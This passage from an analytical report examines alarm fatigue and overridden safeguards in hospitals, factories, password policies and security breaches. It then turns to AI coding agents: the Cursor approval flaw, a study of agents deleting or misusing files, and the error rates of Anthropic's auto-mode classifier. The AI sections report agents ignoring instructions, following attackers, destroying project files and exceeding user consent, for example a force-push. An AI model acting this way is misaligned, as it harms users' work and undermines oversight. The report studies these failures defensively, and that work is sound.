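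The two death counts cover largely different periods. According to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, the 80 deaths come from 98 events that hospitals reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Becker's ASC dates the FDA's 566 deaths to between January 2005 and June 2010. The averages are about 23 and 103 deaths a year, respectively. The periods overlap by 18 months, and some deaths may be in both databases.

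Neither figure measures how many patients die because of alarm fatigue. *Joint Commission issues alert on alarm fatigue* explains that reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary, and ECRI notes that hospitals underreport these events. Since 82% of the 98 events were fatal, hospitals seem to have reported mainly the worst cases. The label "alarm-related" is also broad. Besides failure to respond, the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* lists problems such as devices that sound alike and default settings that nobody changed. A nurse who goes to the wrong machine because two sound the same may be paying full attention. The counts show that failures involving alarms can precede deaths, but not how often needless alarms were the reason.

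### Drug alerts

A drug alert resembles a security gate because it interrupts the work. When a doctor prescribes electronically, the software may warn of, for example, an allergy or an interaction with another drug. The doctor then has to change the prescription or override the alert, often giving a reason. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

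In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors compared a sample of the overrides with patients' records and clinical guidelines. The ranges below come from the individual results that Poly and colleagues list, and they don't fully match the ranges in their summary.

| Subject of the alert | Studies | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 7 | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 2 | 82–98% |
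| Dose | 3 | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 8 | 0–84% |
| Patient's age | 3 | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 4 | 12–88% |

Override rates alone aren't enough to tell which alerts people are right to ignore. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates might wrongly treat the two alerts alike, and a software team could make the same mistake with two scanner rules.

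The wide ranges probably reflect different standards as well as different doctors. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for an override was that they would monitor the patient. Like "I'll fix it later" on GitHub, this is a promise, so the safety of the override depends on whether the doctor followed through.

Alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys offer some evidence of fatigue. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 such alerts over three years. Forty prescribers, or 7% of the total, received more than 20 alerts each and overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate, and the most frequent overriders did slightly worse than the rest. This doesn't support the idea that prescribers who received many alerts overrode more because they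 knew more about kidney disease. Overriding could also cause frequent alerts, since a doctor who keeps prescribing the same drug may keep triggering the same warning.

Prescribers who often override alerts can have good reasons. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The hospitals had already screened these alerts to remove unimportant ones. But about a third of the overrides were inappropriate, and some exposed patients to dangerous falls in blood pressure or heart damage.

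Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed measured harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects. Three of the five took place in intensive care, where the patients whose alerts doctors wrongly overrode may already have been sicker than other patients. The link is therefore evidence that inappropriate overrides matter, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm they cause.

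Too many alerts may also make doctors ignore the useful ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined two Saudi hospitals whose software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines prescribed to inpatients. Doctors overrode 95% of the alerts. Allergy alerts were among those they most often overrode inappropriately, whereas Poly and colleagues' review found most allergy overrides appropriate. The cry-wolf theory and habituation would both predict inappropriate overrides, but the Saudi study's reviewers assessed only 307 of about 4.4 million alerts.

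People can also comply with needless alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found only 28 clinically relevant. Doctors had not overridden 182 of the 382, and at least 154 of those must have been irrelevant, so doctors may have changed many prescriptions that were fine. Similarly, a developer might rewrite safe code to clear a scanner's warning, and an override log wouldn't record the unnecessary change.

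### Defeated machine guards

Nurses and doctors mostly deal with one alarm at a time, but factory workers can disable a safeguard for months. A typical guard is a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door is opened. An operator can defeat the switch by bridging it, removing it, or inserting a spare part that makes it act as if the door were shut.

The best-known figure is that about 37% of protective devices on machines are defeated permanently or at times. It comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), a study by Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues for the German accident insurers. The 37% is the average estimate of 940 people, mostly safety specialists and inspectors, who answered a questionnaire about metalworking firms. Safety specialists employed by the firms gave a lower estimate of just under a third. Later accounts nevertheless treat the 37% as if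 someone had counted the devices. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), for example, says the study had "shown" it.

In one part of the study, inspectors examined 202 cases on site in which a machine's guard had been defeated, and questioned the people involved. The machines weren't especially old, since 58% dated from 1995 or later. Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of cases required no special tool or key. About a quarter of operators said defeating the guard made their work faster or more productive, and about as many said it let them see the process better. More than 9% said they could not do the job otherwise.

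Where operators had defeated a guard to set up a machine or run it automatically, about 30–40% of the machines offered no safe way to do that work. For example, an operator might need to watch a slowly moving tool on a machine that stopped whenever the door was open. A more accurate switch wouldn't help, because the existing one would already be detecting the open door correctly. The machine would need a slow mode in which the operator could work safely with the door open.

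Temporary needs often led to lasting bypasses. When operators bypassed a guard for a particular task, they left it bypassed during automatic running in more than two-thirds of cases, although they could usually have restored it quickly. Bypasses also endanger people who don't know about them. About 5% of operators didn't know that the guard on their own machine was disabled, and they may have relied on it, as code reviewers may rely on a scan that somebody has removed.

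Operators also thought defeat was less dangerous than the inspectors did, rating the danger at 2.53 on average against the inspectors' 4.23, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Apfeld and colleagues suggest that people who often work with a defeated guard and see no accident come to think it is safe. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses at the 202 machines, though some machines may have had more than one accident, and defeat did not necessarily cause all of them.

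Employers tolerated the bypassing of safeguards in almost 60% of the cases, and operators said it was expected of them in about 14%. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown how to do it. A rule that punishes only the operator would not address these causes.

*Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), reports a follow-up survey of 839 people, again mostly safety specialists, from 2020 to 2022. They estimated that workers defeated the guards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% for certain tasks. The fall from 37% may not be real, because the new survey asked about machines instead of protective devices and covered every industry. Still, 57.3% of respondents thought that defeating guards had become less common over the previous decade.

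In the same survey, 45.4% of respondents said workers often or constantly defeated movable guards such as doors, compared with 14.9% for devices that don't enclose the machine, such as light barriers. According to DGUV, this is because such devices usually disturb the work less. A coding agent's sandbox similarly provides protection with less disturbance to the work.

In firms where a supervisor had known of a defeated guard, respondents estimated that workers defeated guards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% where no supervisor had. They were also more likely to report an accident caused by defeat (36.8% against 17.9%). Supervisors may encourage defeat by tolerating it, but they are also more likely to discover it where it is more common. The same respondent answered all these questions, so a negative view of the firm could have influenced every answer.

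The insurers' publications emphasize different remedies. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, blames most tampering on guards that don't suit the way people use the machine. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, considers supervisors the best protection until every workplace has usable guards that resist tampering. The site inspections support redesign more strongly, because stricter supervision can't provide a safe way to do a job that the machine doesn't allow for.

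### Forced password changes

A forced password change is similar to re-approval triggered only by time. Users lose access after a fixed period unless they choose a new password, even if nothing suggests that anyone has stolen the old one. The aim is to lock out an attacker who has stolen the old password without being noticed.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether forced password changes worked at the University of North Carolina, which required one every three months. They obtained encoded passwords from 10,374 closed accounts and used the 7,752 accounts for which they had recovered at least one suitable password. For each account, they chose an old password and a later one, and tried to guess the later one by making small changes to the old one, such as turning `tar!heel1` into `tar!heel2`. Their program tried these changes in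 an order learned from other accounts.

An attacker with unlimited guesses, for example against a stolen encrypted file, would have found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. A login page usually locks an account after a few wrong guesses, but five guesses were enough in 13% of accounts. Zhang and colleagues' better-known figure of 17% comes from trying a list of 50 common changes, which took about four guesses on average when it worked, but sometimes more.

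These results may overstate the weakness slightly, because they leave out accounts whose passwords the researchers never recovered. If the attack had failed on every omitted account, the 41% would fall to about 31%. A forced change still kept out most attackers who were limited to five guesses. The policy had some benefit, but much less than if users had chosen an unrelated password each time.

Users had done as little as the rule allowed, like a reviewer who approves a request without reading it. The habit persisted among users who had already made such a small change, and the unlimited attack succeeded on 63% of their accounts. Strong passwords didn't reliably prevent this. When Zhang and colleagues divided the accounts into five groups by password strength, the attack broke 54% of the weakest group and 22% of the next, but 40–44% of each of the three strongest. They suggest that people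 who had worked to invent a good password may have been unwilling to do it again. This would fit the compliance budget, though they say it needs further testing.

Six years later, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, used the study to argue against the practice. Slashdot's *Frequent Password Changes Are the Enemy of Security, FTC Technologist Says* recounts how Lorrie Cranor questioned the agency's public advice about passwords. Its social media staff replied that the advice must be good because the FTC changed its own passwords every 60 days. Cranor told the agency's chief information officer that frequent changes did little for security and might weaken it. When he asked for research, the North Carolina study was the most relevant she had.

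The American standards institute NIST has since also advised organisations against routine password changes, but it still requires a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password. The password case supports the earlier argument for tying repeated requests to events, since people had learned to answer scheduled requests with almost no thought. The study by Zhang and colleagues supports NIST's reversal because it shows that forced changes achieved less than people assumed. It doesn't show that accounts became safer without them, because the researchers had no comparable passwords from a system without forced changes.

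### Comparison with software gates

Four differences affect how far these records apply to security gates in software.

| Safeguard | Who bears the harm | How soon an error shows | Can the person remove it? | Is there an adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside alarm | The patient | Often within minutes or hours | Often, by silencing it or changing its limits | No |
| Drug alert | The patient | From minutes to months, if anyone makes the connection | Usually only by overriding each alert | No |
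| Machine guard | Mostly the operator and colleagues | At once, when an accident happens | Often, in about 12 minutes | No |
| Forced password change | The user and the organisation | Perhaps never | No, but a trivial change satisfies it | Yes |
| Software gate | Mostly customers, other teams and the company | From minutes for a deleted database to years for a hidden flaw | Often, depending on access rights | Sometimes |

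Machine operators bypass safety guards even though they risk injuring their own hands. Engineers, likewise, might not respect a security gate even if they would be harmed by a breach themselves. Operators seem to underestimate the harm they could suffer, and engineers may do so even more, because the harm from a security flaw is usually slower to appear and further away.

The factory evidence is most useful for gates that people can switch off, and its main lesson is to find out which task the gate makes difficult. Drug alerts are more like gates that people must answer each time. The evidence on them suggests reviewing a sample of overrides for each rule before deciding whether to change the rule or how people respond to it.

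Such a sample is less reassuring when an adversary can disguise a real threat as a routine false alarm, which does not happen with patients' allergies. An attacker can put malicious code in a test folder because developers expect false alarms there, just as Zhang and colleagues' program exploited the small changes that users usually made. Even if a team found that 95% of its past overrides for test code were harmless, that figure would be a poor guide to the next override if an attacker knew about the habit.

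## Incidents in which a check was ignored, switched off or not repeated

In the breaches at 3CX, Target and Uber, a check produced an alert or an approval request before most of the damage occurred. There are fairly good records of what people did next but poor records of why they did it. 3CX is the only case in which someone involved said that earlier alarms had affected the response.

### Antivirus warnings about 3CX's app

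3CX makes an app for phone calls over the internet. In March 2023 its customers were downloading an update into which attackers had inserted malicious code. According to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, a customer asked on 3CX's forum on 22 March whether other people's security software was also reporting the update as a threat. The customer used a product from SentinelOne, which says it blocked and quarantined the installers because of how they behaved.

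TechTarget reported that forum moderators appeared to blame SentinelOne for the alerts and told customers to raise them with that company. About a week after the customer's post, the security firm CrowdStrike announced that the app could have given hackers linked to North Korea a way into thousands of companies.

In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, explained the delay by saying that security products flagged the app quite often, "so I have to be honest we didn't take it that seriously". His explanation fits the cry-wolf theory, but he gave it after the event, and frequent false alarms are a less embarrassing reason than, for example, having nobody free to investigate.

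3CX did respond to the alert by submitting the app to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus programs, but none of them found a virus. The company's own scan before release had also found nothing, and Apple had checked the Mac version without detecting malware. 3CX therefore trusted these checks over the one that raised an alarm. Part of its mistake was too much reliance, in Meyer's sense, because a scanner that looks for known malware can easily miss something new.

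SentinelOne's product acted as a gate for its customers, protecting them as long as they left the app in quarantine. The same alerts were only advisory for 3CX, which could keep distributing the update. Galea thought hundreds of thousands of people had probably downloaded it.

### Malware alerts at Target

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the breach from press reports and expert analyses, without access to Target's own records.

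The attackers reportedly got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed software to send the card data out of the network, and Target's FireEye malware detection system raised an urgent alert. It raised more alerts when the attackers updated their software around midnight on 2 December. Target's antivirus program had also reported malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. The security team didn't act, and Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December.

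The stolen data began to leave the network on 2 December, so Target had about two days after the alert of 30 November to prevent the theft. The later alerts came at about the time the transfers began, but acting on them could still have shortened the theft, which lasted two weeks.

FireEye's system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to, so the system was an advisory check instead of a gate. Target may have had a good reason, since a false alarm could have led the system to delete legitimate software during the busiest shopping weeks of the year.

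The evidence for alert fatigue at Target is weak. The alert had only the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff thought the security team could have taken it for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming". They gave no figure for how many alerts the team received or how many were false. An analyst may instead have investigated the alert and misjudged it, or nobody may have had clear responsibility for following it up.

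### Repeated login requests at Uber

In September 2022, an attacker broke into Uber's systems after a contractor approved the attacker's login. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's own device. Each login attempt sent the contractor a request for approval, which blocked access at first. The attacker kept trying, and the contractor eventually accepted a request. The attacker then got into other employees' accounts, gained wider permissions and downloaded some internal messages.

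Uber doesn't say why the contractor accepted. TechRepublic's *Uber exposes Lapsus$ extortion group for security breach* describes the approval as the result of a trick, though fatigue is the obvious guess. *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again*, a blog post by the consultancy HALOCK, repeats the attacker's claim to have obtained a password by texting an employee while posing as corporate IT. That claim conflicts with Uber's account of how the attacker got the password and doesn't mention the approval. Still, a contractor who believed that the IT department sent the requests might have accepted one while paying full attention.

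Repeated requests can also succeed without fatigue or deception, because the attacker needs only one acceptance and decides how many requests to send. If a person has a constant 5% chance of accepting each request by mistake, the chance of at least one acceptance is 40% after ten requests and 87% after 40.

A more accurate gate wouldn't have helped, because these requests all correctly signalled that somebody was trying to log in. Limiting the number of requests would reduce the risk from mistakes and fatigue, but it would do less against deception, since a person who has been fooled might accept the first request.

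### The Debian random number fault

At Debian, people caused damage by responding to a tool's warnings. Debian is a free operating system whose volunteers package software from other projects, including OpenSSL, a library that generates encryption keys. OpenSSL made its keys unpredictable by mixing data from several sources into a pool. It deliberately included some uninitialised memory, which the program hasn't yet written to. Using such memory is usually a bug, so the debugging tool Valgrind warned about it. These warnings were benign triggers, like the alarms security analysts receive about an administrator's legitimate copying.

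Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006) records that a user asked on 19 April 2006 for a version of OpenSSL that didn't set off Valgrind's warnings. The Debian maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, traced the warnings to two lines of code. On 1 May he asked on an OpenSSL mailing list whether he could remove both, admitting that he didn't know how this would affect the random numbers. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, reproduces the replies. One OpenSSL developer supported removing the lines "if it helps with debugging" and remembered Valgrind reporting "thousands of bogus error messages". Another person confirmed that, without a special setting, users were "flooded with warnings".

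Roeckx removed both lines. One didn't matter, but the other added unpredictable data to the pool. Almost the only thing that still varied was the number the operating system gives each running program. As a result, Debian's tool for making SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote computers, could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

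Debian disclosed the fault on 13 May 2008. *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) advised people to replace every key made with an affected version, and dated the first such version to 17 September 2006. Debian's bug record shows the warnings fixed in an earlier version, on 14 May 2006, so the fault may have lasted from 20 months to two years. It was hard to notice because the numbers from any single run looked random, and the repetition appeared only when somebody compared many runs.

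People complained about the warnings long before they knew about the fault, so hindsight can't have influenced their descriptions. As late as 2007, a developer writing in openssl-dev's *Valgrind complaining about unitialized data* objected to OpenSSL "drowning" a good debugging tool in spam. Removing the noise was a sensible aim, because thousands of harmless warnings can hide a real memory error. It is less clear whether the noise also dulled anyone's attention. It may have made the OpenSSL developer answer too quickly, but that is an inference.

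The way Debian silenced the warnings did more harm than the warnings did. *The perils of security tools* quotes a statement from OpenSSL's side saying that OpenSSL already had a setting to remove only the harmless line. Using it would have suppressed the warnings narrowly, but Roeckx changed the program for every user. Cox blames code in which an essential line looked like an unimportant one, and a casual exchange of e-mails that replaced a review. Edge (2008) adds in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* that Debian never submitted the change to OpenSSL, whose developers would probably have rejected it. The developer who wrote "if it helps with debugging" may have meant that Roeckx could remove the lines only while he tested.

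### An approval that Cursor never asked for again

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Users can connect the agent to other tools through a configuration file that lists the commands for starting those tools. Cursor asked for approval when it first encountered such a file, but Check Point's *CVE-2025-54136* reports that Cursor never checked the file again, even if somebody changed the commands.

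An attacker with write access to a shared project could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless configuration and then replace it with a malicious one. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the new command would run without a warning or another approval request. The flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4, and version 1.3 fixed it. The record doesn't report any actual attacks.

With this flaw, approval of the original file carried over to commands the user had not seen, so a user who had studied the file line by line was as exposed as one who had clicked without looking. The flaw therefore did not depend on the user being tired of approvals. A forced password change is the opposite mistake, because it is required even when nothing has happened.

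Asking for approval again after every change would also have a drawback. If colleagues often made harmless edits to the file, users would soon expect each new request to be harmless. A request that showed only what had changed since the last approval would at least be quick to read.

### 290 reports of agents damaging files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, examines smaller incidents. It covers 290 public reports about 13 coding agent products, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents misused access to files or could have done so. Confirmed harm occurred in 158 reports, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

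A report could have several causes, so the numbers overlap.

| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The AI model took a wrong action, disregarded an instruction or followed an attacker's | 168 |
| The product's safeguards failed or did not suit the task | 218 |
| User review failed | 105 |
| – The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| – The prompt did not show what the action would do | 31 |

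User review contributed to 36% of the reports. In most of these, the user had stopped reviewing, so clearer prompts wouldn't have helped unless they had persuaded the user to keep them on. Zhong and colleagues attribute automatic approval to fatigue, since users can otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. Their interpretation is reasonable, but a report of lost files may not include the user's reason for turning the prompts off.

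Sandboxes caused a similar problem. In 41 reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary tasks, such as running tests or building a project, and the agent then asked to repeat the failed command outside the sandbox. The researchers found that these repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox completely, although they don't count how many users did. Some of the 41 reports also describe sandboxes that were too loose and let agents delete project files.

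In one report, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The user wanted the agent to do exactly what the protection was there to stop, so the cause wasn't a false alarm. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Factory operators likewise often left a guard bypassed after the task that required it. An exception that expired at the end of the task might have saved most of the project. Zhong and colleagues went on to build a filesystem that lets users adjust permissions as the agent works.

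### Hindsight

*Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a press account saying that the alarms should have been "impossible to miss". But the investigators who found them in the logs already knew that there had been a theft and roughly when. If a security team receives 500 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 83 hours a day, the work of more than ten full-time analysts. An investigator who knows which server the attackers used might have to read only a dozen alerts.

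Experts can disagree about how hard an attack was to detect, even when they know the outcome. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff quote a director at the security company McAfee who called the malware at Target "absolutely unsophisticated", and a Homeland Security official who called it "incredibly sophisticated". The staff compare finding suspicious transfers on Target's busy network to looking for a needle in a haystack, but presume that an upload to Russia would have stood out if anyone had found it.

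It is fairer to judge a decision by what people knew when they made it. For 3CX, we can do this roughly with the earlier inequality, which compares the effort of handling an alert with the expected loss from ignoring it. Suppose Galea had learned from experience that only one alert in 50 about the app was real. Investigating would still have been worthwhile if the loss from a real compromise were more than 50 times the effort of the investigation. If a thorough investigation took 200 hours of work, the threshold would be 10,000 hours, or three minutes for each of 200,000 people who download an infected update.

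On these assumptions, 3CX should have investigated the alert further, even though it was right to think that the alert was probably false. But most of the loss would have fallen on its customers, so a calculation based only on the company's own losses may have given a different result. Nobody can make the same calculation for Target without knowing how often its alerts were false.

### What goes unreported

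Incident reports mostly describe real threats that people failed to stop. The 3CX incident would have drawn much less attention if the company had found the malicious code on 22 March, and a false alert would have drawn none. A customer on 3CX's forum asks, in a thread titled *False positive EDR System Alert*, whether an alert about the app is normal or needs investigating. Hardly anyone outside the thread will hear of such an alert unless it turns out to be real.

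People might bypass one gate 1,000 times and another ten times, with each gate's bypasses leading to one breach and one official report. Without the uneventful cases, the two gates can look equally dangerous, even though the risk per bypass would differ by a factor of 100.

The 290 reports have the same gap, and they probably also leave out many minor accidents, because someone who can restore a deleted file with one command has little reason to write about it. Among the reports where the researchers could tell whether the damage was repairable, 40% involved a permanent loss. The reports also leave out harm that nobody notices, unless security researchers discover it. In 83% of the reports that show whether users noticed the harm, they noticed it at once, but users would rarely notice that someone had secretly copied their passwords.

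The choice of sources may also affect which causes seem most common. Of the 290 reports, 205 were GitHub issues, which users typically file to ask developers to fix a product. They have more reason to describe a faulty safeguard there than to admit approving a command without reading it. This could help explain why the product's safeguards appear as a cause twice as often as the user's review.

The reports are not enough to show that automatic approval makes damage more likely. It contributed to about 28% of them, while 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with nearly all prompts off. The closeness of these figures doesn't show that prompts make little difference, because the reports cover many other products and include flaws that never harmed anyone, and some people work without prompts only where an agent can do little damage. To measure the effect, an agent's maker would have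 to compare how often damage occurs with and without prompts in sessions with similar tasks and file access.

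## Trials of redesigned gates

Many trials of redesigned gates measure the friction removed but not the protection kept, because false alarms are plentiful and harmful changes are rare.

### AI systems that sort scanner alerts

An AI system can read each scanner alert together with the surrounding code and discard those it classifies as false before a developer sees them. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, found that the best techniques removed 94–98% of false alerts at low cost. In *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025), a language model that reviewed alerts from the scanner Semgrep cut false ones by 91%, from 225 to 20.

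These percentages don't measure how much protection remains, because a system that discarded every alert would score 100%. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a summary of the wider research, reports that industrial systems of this kind have removed most false alerts while keeping most real ones, but that general-purpose coding agents may suppress real vulnerabilities along with the false alerts. It also warns that some earlier alert classifiers scored well partly because of data leakage, meaning that information about the right answers had reached them before the test.

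How many real alerts a team can afford to lose depends on what its developers were doing with them. Suppose the sorting system discards a share *r* of the real alerts, and developers bypass a share *u*₀ of real alerts before the team installs it and *u*₁ of the remaining ones afterwards. Protection improves only if

*r* < 1 − (1 − *u*₀) / (1 − *u*₁).

By the earlier estimate, developers at XTech bypassed at least 35% of the real secrets that the scanner caught. If sorting the alerts cut that to 5%, the company would be better protected as long as the system discarded fewer than about 32% of the real alerts. For a team whose developers bypass only 10% of real alerts, that limit would be about 5%. The drop in bypasses is an assumption, so a trial would need to measure bypasses as well as discarded real alerts.

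Joos and colleagues tested CodeCureAgent on 1,000 SonarQube warnings. The system rewrites the code if it considers a warning real and adds a suppression if it considers the warning false. It then checks that the project still builds, that the warning has gone without new ones appearing, and that the project's tests pass. It produced a change that passed these checks for 968 warnings, and each change took about four minutes and cost about three cents. The researchers inspected 291 cases by hand and found that 86.3% of the fixes were correct.

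The checks protect against bad repairs better than against bad suppressions, because a suppression removes the warning and breaks no tests, even if the warning was real. About 24 of the 291 judgements were wrong. If the system classed 30% of those 291 warnings as false, as it did in the whole set, between none and about 27% of the warnings it suppressed could have been real. Treating a false warning as real can also do damage. In one project, following SonarQube's advice to delete a seemingly unused field would have broken the program, because code generated by another library needed the field.

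### Better rules and fewer blocking rules

A team can also improve the scanner's rules. Sajadi and colleagues added exceptions to the ten noisiest CodeQL rules, using lessons from 500 false results. One exception covers log entries that contain request numbers generated by the application, but it does not cover values whose names suggest a password.

The exceptions removed 409 of the 500 false results (81.8%). They removed only 15.8% of all the results the ten rules reported, because many exceptions were specific to one project's code. They kept seven of the eight results that matched a known vulnerability. One loss in eight is consistent with a true loss rate from under 1% to over 50%, so the trial gives much stronger evidence about reducing false alarms than about whether real vulnerabilities are still caught.

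Sajadi and colleagues then asked Codex and Claude Code to adapt the rules to individual projects. The agents succeeded in 56% and 62% of 50 tasks when they could start from the researchers' exceptions, and in 28% when they couldn't. One advantage of a rewritten rule over an AI sorting system is that a security team can read the rule once and know what it will ignore in every later scan.

Making the noisiest rules advisory is simpler. Doing so for the two rules about log files would remove 75% of the ten rules' needless stops. But a strict limit on false alarms, like Google's, would also make the rule about user input in file paths advisory, since it raised 1,195 false alarms. That rule checks for flaws that can let an attacker read or overwrite files, so a team may reasonably tolerate more false alarms from it than from a logging rule, as the formula for the best threshold implies.

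### Overrides that require a reason

GitHub's push protection and many hospital drug alerts require users to give a reason before overriding them. No published trial seems to have compared the same gate with and without this requirement, so the case for it rests on vendors' descriptions and indirect evidence.

The effort of giving a reason is unlikely to deter many people. In the earlier example with a 5% false-positive rate, overriding a stop saved an engineer about 13 minutes on average, so typing an explanation would have to take at least that long to change her decision. Firefox's extra clicks didn't deter most users either.

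Requiring developers to give a reason might still work, either because colleagues can read it or because the team learns from it which rule to fix. In both cases, someone has to check whether the reasons are true, because some that XTech's developers gave were doubtful.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do, which makes many approval prompts unnecessary. The operating system enforces the limits, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone reading the command. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the folder where the session started and its subfolders, and have only restricted network access. An agent doesn't need approval, for example, to run a test suite that creates temporary files in the project.

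Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This is the vendor's own figure, and it measures only how often users are interrupted.

The sandbox does not protect the files inside it, so an agent can still overwrite the user's source code or read a password stored in the project. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

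The remaining prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes tests in which agents were given 11 tasks where a routine command had a destructive side effect. Codex tried each command in its sandbox, failed, and asked the user for permission to run it outside. The prompt showed the command but did not indicate the side effect.

### Auto mode step by step

Anthropic's engineering post describes how an action passes through Claude Code's auto mode, where an AI classifier stands in for the user.

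File reads and searches are exempt because they change nothing, and edits to files inside the project are exempt because the user can review them through version control. Actions covered by the user's narrow allow-rules are also exempt.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first gives a one-word verdict. If the filter doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning before it gives a verdict, and can allow the action. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower review adds little delay overall.

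Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks a relevant fact. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

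If the second judgement upholds the block, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually makes one more attempt without interrupting the user. After repeated blocks in an unattended session, Claude Code ends the session, because nobody is there to answer prompts.

### Anthropic's error rates

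Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out, missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage does the same job as an alert-sorting system, and both of its error rates are known. It released about 95% of the harmless actions the filter had flagged and about 11% of the real overreach the filter had caught.

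Raising the filter's threshold would have been a worse way to remove the false alarms. The filter has a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 2.9 under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. A higher threshold could cut its false-positive rate to 0.4%, but the filter would then catch only about 59% of the overreach. The two stages together catch 83%, so the slower reasoning seems to improve the judgement itself.

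The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The 0.4% may also understate how often the classifier is wrong about the actions it judges. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 actions were exempt, and if half were, the rate among the rest would be 0.8%.

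In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had consented to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which can erase other people's work from the shared history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is much safer than working without approval prompts, but arguably less safe than approving every action carefully. It recommends personal review for high-stakes infrastructure.

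### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April. The researchers wrote 128 requests for work on servers and deployments. Each had a clear aim but left the target, scope or risk of the change unclear. While trying to carry out the requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared how auto mode treated each action with the correct decision.

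Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. Among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Correct decision | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Exempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 27 | 64 | 51 | 142 |
| Allow | 22 | 47 | 42 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 111 | 93 | 253 |

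The classifier did no better than chance on these tasks, blocking 30% of the actions it should have blocked and 32% of those it should have allowed.

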